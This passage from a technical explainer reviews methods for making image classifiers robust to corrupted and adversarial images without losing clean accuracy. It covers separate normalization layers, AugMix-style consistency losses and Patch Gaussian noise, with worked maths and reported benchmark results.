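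Separate layers therefore let the network scale channels differently for each type of image. For a channel that responds to fine detail, the auxiliary layer can learn a scale near zero, which almost removes the channel when the image is noisy, while the main layer keeps it at full strength for clean images. The network can then use fine detail where it is reliable without having to detect whether the image is clean. On this account, separate layers help by reducing the conflict between two tasks, and correcting the running statistics is at most part of the benefit.

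### Adding instance normalization

Wang and colleagues extended the design in 2021 for AugMax, their version of AugMix that searches for the blend on which the network performs worst. AugMax images differ greatly from one another as well as from clean images, so Wang and colleagues wanted a layer that could also handle differences between individual images.

Wang and colleagues' dual batch-and-instance normalization (DuBIN) layer splits the channels in half. One half goes through instance normalization, which normalizes each image separately. The other half goes through batch normalization, which uses separate layers for clean and augmented images. DuBIN then joins the halves.

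They also found that in three layers of a WideResNet-40-2 trained on CIFAR-100 with separate batch normalization alone, the average variance was 27 to 30% higher for AugMax images than for clean ones. With instance normalization added, the difference was only 11 to 16%.

Even the larger difference is modest. If the two kinds of image had equal means and one had 30% more variance, an equal blend would give the clean values a standard deviation of 0.93 instead of 1, compared with 0.60 in the invented example used earlier to explain blending. Averages over channels can hide larger differences in individual channels, and Wang and colleagues do not report the means. Still, these figures make it less likely that blended variances alone cause a large loss of clean accuracy.

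Wang and colleagues tested the parts of their design on the same type of network, averaging over three random seeds. The table gives accuracy on corrupted images:

| Augmentation | Normalization | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | Ordinary batch | 89.01% | 64.56% |
| AugMix | Separate batch | 89.11% | 64.07% |
| AugMix | Ordinary batch, with instance | 89.17% | 63.94% |
| AugMix | Separate batch, with instance | 89.74% | 65.02% |
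| AugMax | Separate batch | 89.60% | 65.06% |
| AugMax | Separate batch, with instance | 90.67% | 66.35% |

For AugMix, any effect of separate batch normalization alone was too small to distinguish from the variation between seeds, which is 0.2 to 0.6 points for most of these figures. Adding instance normalization as well helped a little. The clearest improvement came from adding instance normalization to AugMax, which raised accuracy by more than a point on both datasets.

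This comparison covers only corrupted images, so it does not show whether the layers protect clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues give clean accuracy only for the complete method. On CIFAR-100, a ResNeXt-29 reached 80.70%, which is 0.75 points above ordinary training, whereas AugMix lowered that network's accuracy. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 reached 67.62%, which is 2.2 points below ordinary training and a slightly larger drop than AugMix's, so separate layers do not always prevent a loss of clean accuracy.

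### A set of layers for each augmentation

Xie and colleagues also tried three sets of normalization layers: the main set for images without AutoAugment, one auxiliary set for AutoAugment images and another for adversarial images. This raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, from 77.6% to 77.9%, but the gain disappeared in the largest networks.

Unaltered images in the main layers did harm on CIFAR-10, but ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images, so the main layers had less opportunity to overfit. Images without AutoAugment probably also still had the usual random cropping and mirroring. The improvement is small, and each extra version of a batch increases the computation needed for training.

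### A parallel branch for frequency patterns

Vaish and colleagues combined separate normalization layers with their Fourier-basis augmentation, which adds a striped pattern to each colour channel. The patterned images pass through the auxiliary layers, while mirrored and cropped images pass through the main ones. The loss is the average of the two classification losses. The table gives the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18.

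| Dataset | No patterns | Patterns, single set of layers | Patterns, auxiliary layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.15% | 92.36% | 94.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.27% | 72.34% | 77.91% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 63.56% | 59.04% | 62.52% |
| ImageNet | 68.9% | 66.7% | 68.2% |

With a single set of normalization layers, the patterns lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 to 5.9 points. With the parallel branch, the largest drop was about one point, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose. The parallel branch also improved robustness. Accuracy on CIFAR-100-C was 48.30% without patterns, 58.70% with patterns and a single set of layers, and 62.53% with patterns and the parallel branch.

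The Tiny ImageNet result depends on the choice of baseline. Vaish and colleagues also list a plain network at 61.64%, which would turn the one-point loss into a 0.9-point gain. The table uses the higher baseline because the 61.64% figure is identical to the one in Wang and colleagues' earlier study.

These runs differ in more than whether the normalization layers are separate. With a single set of layers, the network trained only on patterned images. The parallel branch reintroduced images without patterns, and its layers included the instance normalization from AugMax. Any of these changes could have raised clean accuracy.

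A second experiment helps separate them. Vaish and colleagues trained a compact convolutional transformer, which processes an image with a few convolutional layers and then a transformer. Because it uses layer normalization, they gave it no parallel layers and trained it on both kinds of image with every weight shared.

On ImageNet, the transformer's clean accuracy rose from 76.4% to 76.9%, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 43.9% to 51.9%. A ResNet-50 with separate layers improved by similar amounts, from 75.6% to 76.5% on clean images and from 39.2% to 46.2% on corrupted ones. The transformer improved without separate parameters, so the images without patterns probably account for much of the recovery in the convolutional networks too.

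The CIFAR-100 results only slightly support separate layers. The patterns lowered accuracy by 0.9 points for the transformer and by 0.4 points for the ResNet-18 with separate layers, but the two networks differ in many other ways that could explain the gap.

### Separate parameters in transformers

A transformer with layer normalization can still have a separate scale and shift for each kind of image. Rebuffi and colleagues tried this with the vision transformer described earlier, again training it on clean and adversarial ImageNet images. They also tried separating other small groups of weights:

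- the embedder, which converts patches of the image into lists of numbers
- the positional embedding, which records where each patch lies
- the classification token, a learned list of 768 numbers that the network processes alongside the patches

Ordinary training on clean images gave an accuracy of 82.64%. The table shows clean accuracy after training on both kinds of image.

| Separate for each kind of image | Additional parameters | Clean accuracy |
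|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 82.37% |
| Classification token | 768 | 83.56% |
| Layer-normalization scales and shifts | 38,000 | 83.63% |
| Positional embedding | 151,000 | 83.65% |
| Embedder | 591,000 | 83.51% |

With all four choices, clean accuracy rose by about one point instead of falling by 0.3 points. With the parameters learned from adversarial images, each network also scored about 50% under attack, compared with zero for the fully shared network. The classification token did as well as the other choices and added only 768 parameters to a network of 86 million.

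The network needs a signal that indicates whether an image is clean or augmented, and either separate normalization layers or a single extra input can provide it. This fits the view that the separate layers act as a switch between the two kinds of image better than the view that they help by correcting the normalization statistics.

Separate layers may help less with ordinary corruptions. A network with shared layers could learn to respond to heavy grain because it is easy to detect, but may struggle to recognize a hard-to-see adversarial change of 4 brightness steps. That might be one reason why separate parameters gained a full point here but only 0.2 points in Merchant and colleagues' experiment with RandAugment.

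### Choosing a layer at test time

Separate layers create a problem after training. The training program can choose the right layers for each image because it did the augmenting itself. In use, a camera may deliver a sharp picture and then a foggy one, with nothing to indicate which layers the network should use.

The standard solution is to use the main layers for all test images, but this can lose some of the robustness that the augmentation was meant to provide. Merchant and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-2 with RandAugment and measured an average error on CIFAR-10-C of 15.9% with one set of normalization layers and 19.1% with separate layers. For the larger WideResNet-28-10, the error rose from 13.2% to 17.1%. Both networks were still much more robust than those trained without RandAugment, which had errors of 27.7% and 24.4%.

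Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many corrupted images the network will meet. For the smaller network, separate layers gained 0.5 points on clean images and lost 3.2 on corrupted ones. If $r$ is the share of corrupted images, the gains and losses balance when

$$0.5\,(1-r) = 3.2\,r,$$

which gives $r \approx 0.14$. If more than about one image in seven is corrupted, with the same mixture of damage as in the benchmark, the ordinary RandAugment network makes fewer errors overall. For the larger network, the balance point is about one in fourteen.

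There was no such loss on ImageNet. Merchant and colleagues found that separation lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 70.8 to 69.2 when they used the main layers. With the main layers alone, AdvProp lowered EfficientNet-B0's error from 70.7 to 66.2.

Using the auxiliary layers for every image usually lowers clean accuracy. An EfficientNet-B0 trained with AdvProp scored 77.1% with its main layers and 73.7% with its auxiliary ones on clean ImageNet images. In Addepalli and colleagues' WideResNet-34-10, using the auxiliary layers instead of the main ones lowered clean accuracy from 88.90% to 76.17%.

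Using the wrong running statistics can cause much of this damage. In one experiment, the two kinds of image shared a scale and shift, and only the statistics were separate. Switching to the wrong statistics still lowered clean accuracy from 88.61% to 78.69%, even though the two sets of statistics were very similar. Separating the statistics had not improved clean accuracy in that experiment.

Merchant and colleagues avoided the choice by running each image through the network twice, once with each set of layers, and combining the predicted probabilities:

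$$p = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{main}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{aux}}.$$

On CIFAR-10, a simple average ($\lambda = 0.5$) recovered much of the lost robustness while keeping a gain in clean accuracy. The main layers alone were highly sensitive to high-frequency noise, and averaging removed most of that sensitivity. On ImageNet, averaging raised clean accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered the mean corruption error by 2.4. But it doubles the computation needed to classify each image.

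Rebuffi and colleagues found a cheaper way, which is to blend the separate parameters themselves before classifying anything:

$$\phi = \beta\,\phi_{\text{clean}} + (1-\beta)\,\phi_{\text{adv}}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight on the clean parameters, not the shift of a normalization layer. The network then needs only one pass per image. With separate classification tokens and $\beta = 0.9$, their vision transformer scored 83.69% on clean ImageNet images and 70.07% on ImageNet-C, compared with 82.64% and 64.45% after ordinary training. Averaging predictions from two passes gave almost the same results, 83.62% and 70.04%. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because Rebuffi and colleagues chose $\beta$ by its average score on eight test sets, including these two.

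Blending works because the two settings share almost all of their weights. When Rebuffi and colleagues blended two independently trained transformers, one trained on clean images and one on adversarial images, accuracy dropped immediately on both kinds of image. Their successful blends used a transformer with layer normalization. Blending a network with separate batch-normalization layers would also require blending the running statistics or estimating new ones.

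## Consistency losses

Consistency losses penalize a network for making different predictions on an image and its augmented versions. They add nothing to the network, so unlike separate normalization layers, they don't require choosing a layer at test time.

Let $f(x)$ be the network's predicted probabilities for a clean image $x$ with label $y$, let $\tilde{x}$ be an augmented version, and let $\lambda$ be a weight. Training on both images with their labels minimizes

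$$\mathcal{L}(f(x),y) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(f(\tilde{x}),y).$$

A consistency loss replaces the second term with a measure $D$ of how much the two predictions differ:

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x),y) + \lambda\,D\big(f(x),f(\tilde{x})\big).$$

*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) compares both kinds of objective on X-rays, mammograms and ultrasound images.

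The consistency term does not use the label, so it is zero even if the network calls both the clean and the foggy picture of a truck a cat, with equal confidence. Only the label loss pushes the shared answer to be correct. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) compares 13 models by how consistently they classify perturbed images. Clean accuracy alone predicted their ranking on unfamiliar corruptions with a rank correlation of 0.99, and consistency on clean data added almost nothing. Consistency did correlate (0.79) with how far a model's robustness exceeded what its clean accuracy would predict. Both results are tentative because there were only 13 models, and the comparison concerns consistency at test time, not the effect of training for it.

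### How AugMix makes its images

AugMix made this kind of loss popular in research on corruption. For each training image, the program does the following:

1. It makes three copies and puts each through its own chain of one, two or three random operations, such as rotation or posterizing, which reduces the number of colour levels. The strength of each operation is also random.
2. It draws three random weights that add up to one and blends the copies pixel by pixel.
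3. It draws a random number $m$ between 0 and 1 and blends the result with the original.
4. It repeats these steps to make a second augmented image.
5. It runs the network on the original and both augmented images, then calculates the loss.

If $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the chains and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ their weights, each augmented image is

$$\tilde{x} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,c_i(x).$$

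With the default settings, all values of $m$ are equally likely, so the original image makes up half of the result on average. Hendrycks and colleagues blend the images because a long chain of operations can make a picture unrecognizable. Blending the outputs of several chains adds variety while keeping the result close to the original.

The loss for one training image is

$$\mathcal{L}(p_0,y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2),$$

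where $p_0$ is the prediction for the clean image, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are those for the augmented images, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The label loss applies to the clean image only. The augmented images affect training only through the consistency term.

### The Jensen–Shannon divergence

The divergence measures how far the three predictions are from their average $M$:

$$M = \frac{p_0+p_1+p_2}{3}, \qquad \mathrm{JS} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_k\,\|\,M), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{M_i}.$$

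KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when $p$ and $M$ are identical and grows as they move apart.

Suppose a network must classify a picture of a truck as either truck or car. It predicts (0.9, 0.1) for the clean image and (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7) for two augmented versions, so the average prediction is (0.6, 0.4). The three KL terms are 0.226, 0 and 0.184, and their mean, the divergence, is 0.137 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). *How to augment your ViTs?* (Umakantha, Golestaneh and colleagues, 2021) reports that AugMix uses a weight of 12, which gives a penalty of about 1.64. The label loss is only −ln 0.9 = 0.105, so the disagreement between predictions contributes far more to this image's total loss than the label does.

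Hendrycks and colleagues found that comparing the clean image with one augmented image worked less well than comparing it with two, and that adding a third helped very little.

In practice, it matters whether the predicted label changes, but a yes-or-no measure of this gives gradient descent no usable gradient. *Robust Alignment* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence as a smooth substitute.

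### Why the divergence has a limit

The divergence of three predictions cannot exceed ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. The average $M$ contains one third of each prediction, so no probability $p_i$ can be more than three times $M_i$, and no logarithm in the formula can exceed ln 3. The divergence reaches this limit only when the network assigns probability 1 to a different category for each image.

Another way to see the limit uses the entropy $H$, which measures how spread out a prediction is. Englesson and Azizpour (2021), in *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels*, give a general formula that, for three equally weighted predictions, becomes

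$$\mathrm{JS} = H(M) - \tfrac{1}{3}\big[H(p_0)+H(p_1)+H(p_2)\big].$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the three predictions is the average information that a label drawn from one of them, chosen at random, gives about which prediction it came from. It cannot exceed ln 3 nats, the information needed to identify one of three equally likely sources. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a different limit, the logarithm of the number of categories. Both are correct, but ln 3 is lower when there are more than three categories.

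The limit matters when an augmentation has destroyed the object. A label loss on such an image has no maximum. It is 6.9 if the network gives the correct label a probability of one in a thousand, and 13.8 at one in a million. A few ruined images could dominate the loss and teach the network to guess a label such as "truck" from accidental details. These images are, in effect, mislabelled. Englesson and Azizpour proved that tighter bounds on a loss reduce the worst-case harm that random labelling errors can do to the best classifier.

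At a weight of 12, however, the maximum penalty is still 13.2, so ruined images can still do harm. The limit mainly affects the gradient. Suppose there are two categories, and the network gives the correct label 99% on the clean image and one augmented image, but only 1% on the other augmented image. A label loss on that last image would raise the correct category's raw score nearly five times as strongly as the consistency loss does. At 0.1% instead of 1%, the ratio would be over 30. At 50%, the consistency loss would have the stronger effect, by a factor of about three. The limit therefore protects mainly against ruined images that the network confidently places in the wrong category.

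### Robustness and clean accuracy

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts of AugMix separately on a WideResNet. The table gives error rates on corrupted images.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring and cropping | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| One random chain | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| One random chain, consistency loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Blended chains | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Blended chains, consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

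The loss lowered the blended version's error on CIFAR-10-C from 13.1% to 11.2%. This is a gain in robustness and does not show how the loss affected clean accuracy. Averaged over four networks, the full method had a clean error of 5.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.4% for ordinary training, but that comparison does not isolate the loss's effect.

*PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) tested its augmentation with and without a consistency loss, using ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100. Adding the loss raised accuracy on corrupted images from 68.8% to 71.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.1% to 85.9%. The clean-accuracy cost therefore rose from the 0.9 points given earlier to 2.1 points. The extra 1.2 points are about 60 of the 5,000 validation images, and part of that could be due to chance.

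On CIFAR-10, the consistency loss may have raised clean accuracy instead. PRIME scored 94.2% on clean images with the loss and about 93.4% without it. This comparison is looser because the runs without the loss, described earlier, used images augmented before training. On ImageNet-100, however, augmenting the images in advance hardly changed clean accuracy.

In 2025, Siedel and colleagues added the Jensen–Shannon loss to a pipeline that already combined style transfer, synthetic images and TrivialAugment, which applies one random standard operation to each image. The table compares the effects of the loss in percentage points.

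| Pipeline and dataset | Change in clean accuracy | Change in accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| PRIME, ImageNet-100 | −1.2 | +2.8 |
| Siedel and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | −0.25 | +0.23 |
| Siedel and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | −0.33 | −0.76 |
| Siedel and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | +0.27 | −2.94 |

The changes in clean accuracy in the last three rows are too small to interpret, since each figure comes from the best of three runs. The loss gave no clear gain in robustness either, and on Tiny ImageNet robustness fell by almost three points. Siedel and colleagues report that their pipeline leaves almost no overfitting, so a further penalty may have little to improve in a network already trained on such varied images.

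### Training transformers

Vision transformers have benefited more clearly. Umakantha and colleagues trained a small vision transformer and a ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet for 100 epochs, with and without the Jensen–Shannon loss. They used several augmentations, including RandAugment, AugMix and their own StyleAug.

StyleAug uses adaptive instance normalization to give each image the style of another image in the same batch, so it needs no collection of paintings. It then blends the result with the original image, which usually makes up between 40% and 60% of the blend, so some of the original texture remains visible.

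The consistency loss raised the transformer's clean accuracy with every augmentation, and StyleAug with the loss gave the best result. Accuracy on corrupted images also rose by close to five points in many cases. The loss raised the ResNet-50's clean accuracy with some augmentations and lowered it with others.

Overfitting is a likely reason for the difference. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, which builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears. A transformer has fewer such assumptions and must learn more from its training images, so it overfits more easily on a dataset the size of ImageNet. The loss helped even when the only augmentation was random cropping, which suggests that much of the gain came from regularization in general rather than from removing texture.

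When Umakantha and colleagues added the consistency loss, they also moved the label loss from an augmented image to the original, which had undergone only light cropping and mirroring. Some of the gain in clean accuracy may therefore have come from training on labelled, nearly clean images. To isolate the effect of the consistency loss, they would need another run with the same three images and a label loss on each.

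Martínez-Martínez and colleagues reverse this arrangement for medical images, applying the label loss to adversarial images and using clean and AugMix images only in the Jensen–Shannon term. They report that clean accuracy remained high, so a label loss on clean images may not always be necessary.

### The cost in computation

AugMix runs the network on three images where ordinary training uses one, so its 180-epoch run on ImageNet processes as many images as 540 ordinary epochs. Training time can increase by a smaller factor, because loading data and other work do not triple. Siedel and colleagues timed NoisyMix, which combines AugMix, noise, blended images and the Jensen–Shannon loss. An epoch took 2.1 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 times as long on Tiny ImageNet.

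A fair test should therefore give the network trained without the consistency loss the same amount of computation, through either more epochs or more labeled augmented images. Umakantha and colleagues matched the number of epochs but not the computation. They also reduced the transformer's batch size from 400 to 150 when using the loss, because three versions of each image take up more memory. Over 100 epochs, the network with the loss therefore received about 2.7 times as many weight updates. Transformers often need long training, so the extra updates could explain part of the improvement.

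Training PRIME on ImageNet-100 with the consistency loss took more computation than training without it, so unequal computation cannot explain the lower clean accuracy. Training with the loss for 1.5 times as many epochs raised clean accuracy only from 85.9% to 86.1%, still a percentage point below the shorter run without the loss. Under-training probably did not cause most of the drop.

The computing time that a consistency loss takes may be more useful elsewhere. Siedel and colleagues trained their pipeline on CIFAR-100 for 600 epochs without the loss, adding noise and random erasing. The pipeline reached 83.12% accuracy on clean images and 74.9% on corrupted ones. NoisyMix, trained for the same number of epochs with broadly similar computing time per epoch, reached 81.77% and 72.78%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the pipeline also used a million synthetic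 images.

### Agreement and lost detail

An augmentation may remove the only detail that separates two categories. Suppose two species of bird differ only in the barring on their feathers, and style transfer erases it. The stylized pictures of the two species look alike, so the best prediction is 50% for each. On clean pictures, the network could give the correct species a probability near 100%, but the consistency loss penalizes it for giving a higher probability there than on the stylized pictures.

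We can calculate the best compromise for one clean and two stylized pictures. If $p$ is the probability of the correct species on the clean picture, the loss is

$$-\ln p + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big((p,1-p);(0.5,0.5);(0.5,0.5)\big).$$

The minimum is at $p \approx 0.98$ with a weight of 1 and $p \approx 0.64$ with a weight of 12. A heavily weighted consistency loss can therefore remove most of the confidence that the detail would justify.

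The predicted species is still correct at 64%, so this ideal network loses confidence but not accuracy. A real network is more likely to make mistakes with such a small margin, because a slight error in what it has learned can push the probability of the correct species below 50%. The harm should be greatest when categories are similar and the augmentation often erases the features that distinguish them. Some augmentations also change the category itself. Hendrycks and colleagues show how changing a bird's colours can turn it into another species, and the network should then give different answers for the two pictures.

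The transformer experiments suggest that losing detail need not be harmful overall. When Umakantha and colleagues tested the transformer on pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the version trained with the consistency loss classified them by shape much more often. Its clean accuracy was also higher, so any accuracy it lost by relying less on texture was smaller than the gain from the rest of the training.

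### Conflicting gradients

The consistency loss can also work against the label loss. In the truck example, the network gives the correct label a probability of 90% on the clean image. Raising that probability slightly would lower the label loss at a rate of 1.1 per unit of probability but raise the weighted consistency penalty at a rate of 7.2. Considering the clean prediction alone, gradient descent therefore lowers the probability of the correct label. It also raises the probability of "truck" on the augmented image from 30%, as intended.

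Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, studied this conflict using adversarial images. They applied a label loss to both clean and adversarial images and penalized differences between the network's internal features for the two. With a plain penalty, the penalty's gradient and the label loss's gradient pointed in opposite directions for more than 40% of the network's parameters.

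Despite that figure, the two objectives were mostly unrelated, not strongly opposed. Two unrelated gradients would disagree on about half of the parameters by chance, and the average similarity that Waseda and colleagues measured was close to zero.

Better evidence of conflict comes from splitting the penalty in two. If $z$ and $\tilde{z}$ are the features of the clean and altered images, and $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) tells the training program to treat a quantity as fixed, then for the purpose of calculating gradients the penalty is proportional to

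$$D\big(\tilde{z},\mathrm{sg}(z)\big) + D\big(\mathrm{sg}(\tilde{z}),z\big).$$

The first term moves the altered image's features towards the clean ones. The second moves the clean features towards the altered ones, which may be less useful for classification. Waseda and colleagues found that the second term alone conflicted strongly with the label loss, and that the conflict largely disappeared when they trained with only the first.

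Removing the second term did not reliably improve clean accuracy by itself, as the table shows.

| Training | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain penalty | 82.93% | 60.23% | 86.25% | 61.70% |
| Stop-gradient | 82.47% | 61.55% | 86.60% | 61.82% |
| Separate normalization | 84.35% | 62.41% | 87.13% | 62.72% |
| Both | 85.51% | 67.04% | 88.27% | 67.87% |

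Stop-gradient alone changed clean accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.3 points. Combined with separate normalization, it raised clean accuracy by 2 to 7 points over the plain penalty. Waseda and colleagues suggest that stop-gradient weakens the penalty, so clean and adversarial features move further apart and fit shared normalization layers less well. Separate layers would remove that disadvantage.

They then added a small network that predicts the clean features from the adversarial ones, so the two sets of features no longer had to match directly. This raised the ResNet-18's clean accuracy to 87.23% on CIFAR-10 and 67.64% on CIFAR-100. They measured the difference with cosine distance, which is simpler than the Jensen–Shannon divergence and depends only on the angle between two feature vectors. They found that comparing features could preserve clean accuracy better than comparing predictions.

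All these experiments used adversarial images, so the conflict may again be weaker for noise or style transfer. AugMix's consistency term also acts on the clean prediction, so applying stop-gradient to that prediction and changing nothing else would test this directly.

### Blending images without the loss

*Puzzle Mix* (Kim, Choo and Song, 2020) uses AugMix images without a consistency loss. The method combines two training pictures. It finds the regions of each that most affect the network's loss, then cuts and moves pieces so that those regions remain visible. It also mixes the labels, for example into 60% truck and 40% cat.

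In one training run, Kim and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, applying Puzzle Mix to pairs of AugMix images and leaving out AugMix's Jensen–Shannon loss. Puzzle Mix needs one extra pass through the network per batch to find the important regions, while the Jensen–Shannon loss needs two.

| Training | Clean error | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.14% | 49.08% |
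| AugMix, with consistency loss | 20.45% | 32.22% |
| Puzzle Mix | 15.95% | 42.46% |
| Puzzle Mix on AugMix images, no consistency loss | 16.50% | 29.91% |

Puzzle Mix combined with AugMix images had lower error than AugMix on both clean and corrupted images, so the consistency loss is not essential for this level of robustness. Most of the improvement on clean images came from Puzzle Mix. Adding AugMix images to it raised clean error by 0.55 points and lowered error on corrupted images by 12.55 points.

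Kim and colleagues did not report a run with both the loss and the combination, so the table does not show whether the loss would have helped further. Not every kind of blending works this well. When Hendrycks and colleagues combined AugMix with Mixup, which overlays two whole pictures and mixes their labels, error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 11.2% to 13.3%. Siedel and colleagues added Mixup and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another, to their pipeline. Clean accuracy fell by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, 1.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny ImageNet, and robustness fell on all three.

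## Keeping clean data in training

In several experiments on separate normalization layers and consistency losses, part of the recovered accuracy came from clean or lightly altered images that the new method had brought back into training. A simpler remedy is to keep clean data in training without changing the network or the loss function. The training program can corrupt only part of each image, leave some images in every batch clean, or finish training on clean images. In each case, the clean share (the fraction of the training data or of the loss that comes from clean images) can be tuned.

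### Noise on part of the image

Patch Gaussian, an augmentation that Gontijo Lopes and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds Gaussian noise to one square of each image and leaves the rest unchanged. For each image, the centre of the square is a random point in the image, and the standard deviation of the noise is a random value between zero and a maximum.

This augmentation lies between two older ones. If the square covers the whole image, the result is ordinary noise training, which usually improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. If the square is small and the noise is very strong, the noise erases that part of the image, much as Cutout does. Cutout usually improves clean accuracy but not robustness. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues looked for settings in between that would improve both.

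The squares chosen for CIFAR-10 were 25 pixels wide, with noise up to a standard deviation of 1.0, ten times the maximum chosen for noise over the whole image. At full strength, the noise turns more than 60% of mid-grey values in the square completely black or white. But the square often extends past the edge, so on average it covers only about 40% of a 32-by-32 image. On ImageNet, the width varied up to 250 pixels and the square covered about a quarter of the image on average, so most pixels stay clean on both datasets.

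The table gives results for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Corruption error is relative to the same network after ordinary training, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

| Dataset and augmentation | Clean accuracy | Corruption error | Corruption error without noise types |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 96.2% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, Cutout | 96.8% | 1.265 | 1.185 |
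| CIFAR-10, noise on whole image | 94.1% | 0.887 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian | 96.6% | 0.797 | 0.858 |
| ImageNet, none | 76.4% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ImageNet, Cutout | 76.2% | 1.007 | 1.005 |
| ImageNet, noise on whole image | 75.6% | 0.898 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet, Patch Gaussian | 76.0% | 0.872 | 0.969 |

On CIFAR-10, adding noise to the whole image lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points, while Patch Gaussian raised it by 0.4 points and was also more robust. That gain is only 40 test images, but a second network, Shake-Shake, gained the same amount. Patch Gaussian also helped with corruptions other than noise, while noise over the whole image barely helped with those.

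On ImageNet, the loss in clean accuracy shrank from 0.8 points to 0.4. The 0.4-point loss depends partly on how Gontijo Lopes and colleagues chose their settings. They picked the most robust model that reached a minimum clean accuracy, set at 76.0% for this network, and Patch Gaussian scored exactly 76.0%. A gentler setting might have reduced clean accuracy less but also protected less. They also checked the minimum on the test images, which makes the reported accuracies slightly optimistic.

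With smaller squares, weaker noise, AutoAugment and 180 epochs of training, Patch Gaussian raised the ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 77.0% to 77.3% and lowered its corruption error from 0.855 to 0.779. The gain in clean accuracy is small enough to be chance, but there was no sign that clean accuracy fell.

The benefit carried over to object detection, in which a network must locate objects as well as name them. On the COCO dataset, a detector scored 33.2 on clean images after ordinary training, 29.3 after training with noise over the whole image, and 34.2 after training with Patch Gaussian. On noisy images, both kinds of noise training raised the score from 11.6 to 26.1.

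Patch Gaussian probably works because it leaves part of every training image intact, so the network can lower its loss by using fine detail where it is reliable and ignoring it where it is not. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues found in frequency tests that training with noise over the whole image made the first layer insensitive to high frequencies. Patch Gaussian let high frequencies through that layer while keeping the final predictions fairly insensitive to high-frequency disturbances. On images that contained only high frequencies, the Patch Gaussian network did about as well as an ordinary one, and the network trained on full-image noise did much worse. These tests exaggerate the contrast because their full-image noise was stronger than the noise used for the accuracy figures.

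Scattered noise also leaves most of an image intact. Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 using only noisy images, with various kinds of random noise. Without noise, the network had a clean error of 23.2% and an average error of 51.3% on corrupted images. Noise resembling Gaussian noise, spread over every pixel, lowered the corrupted error to 46.3% at the stronger of two settings but raised the clean error by 5.8 points, to 29.0%. Setting at most 3% of the pixel values to their extremes lowered the corrupted error almost as far, to 47.2%, and raised the clean error by only 0.4 points, to 23.6%. The benchmark includes a similar kind of scattered noise, but training with scattered noise also gave slightly better results than the Gaussian-like noise on the corruptions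 that are not noise.

### Clean images in every batch

The training program can instead leave whole images clean. If $q$ is the clean share, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_q = q\,\mathcal{L}(f(x),y) + (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(\tilde{x}),y)\big].$$

The program can apply this formula by corrupting only a fraction $1-q$ of the images in each batch, or by processing the clean and corrupted versions of every image and weighting the two losses. The average loss is the same either way, but the second method takes twice as much computation.

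The linear model of noise training shows what the mixture does. There, noise of variance $s$ shrinks the weight on a direction of variance $v$ to $v/(v+s)$ of its true value. Clean examples contribute no noise penalty, so the average penalty falls from $s\hat{w}^2$ to $(1-q)s\hat{w}^2$, and the best weight becomes

$$\hat{w} = \frac{v}{v+(1-q)s}\,w.$$

The table applies this to a weak direction with variance 0.01 and noise with variance 0.04. Errors are percentages of the signal in that direction, so a model that ignored the direction would have an error of 100%.

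| Clean share | Weight kept | Error on clean inputs | Error on noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 44% | 89% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 25% | 125% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 400% |

Making half of the examples clean reduces the clean error by almost a third and increases the noisy error by only a ninth. The first clean examples barely raise the noisy error because training on noise alone gives the weight that minimizes it, and small changes in the weight near that minimum have little effect on the error. As the share of clean examples grows, the noisy error rises faster.

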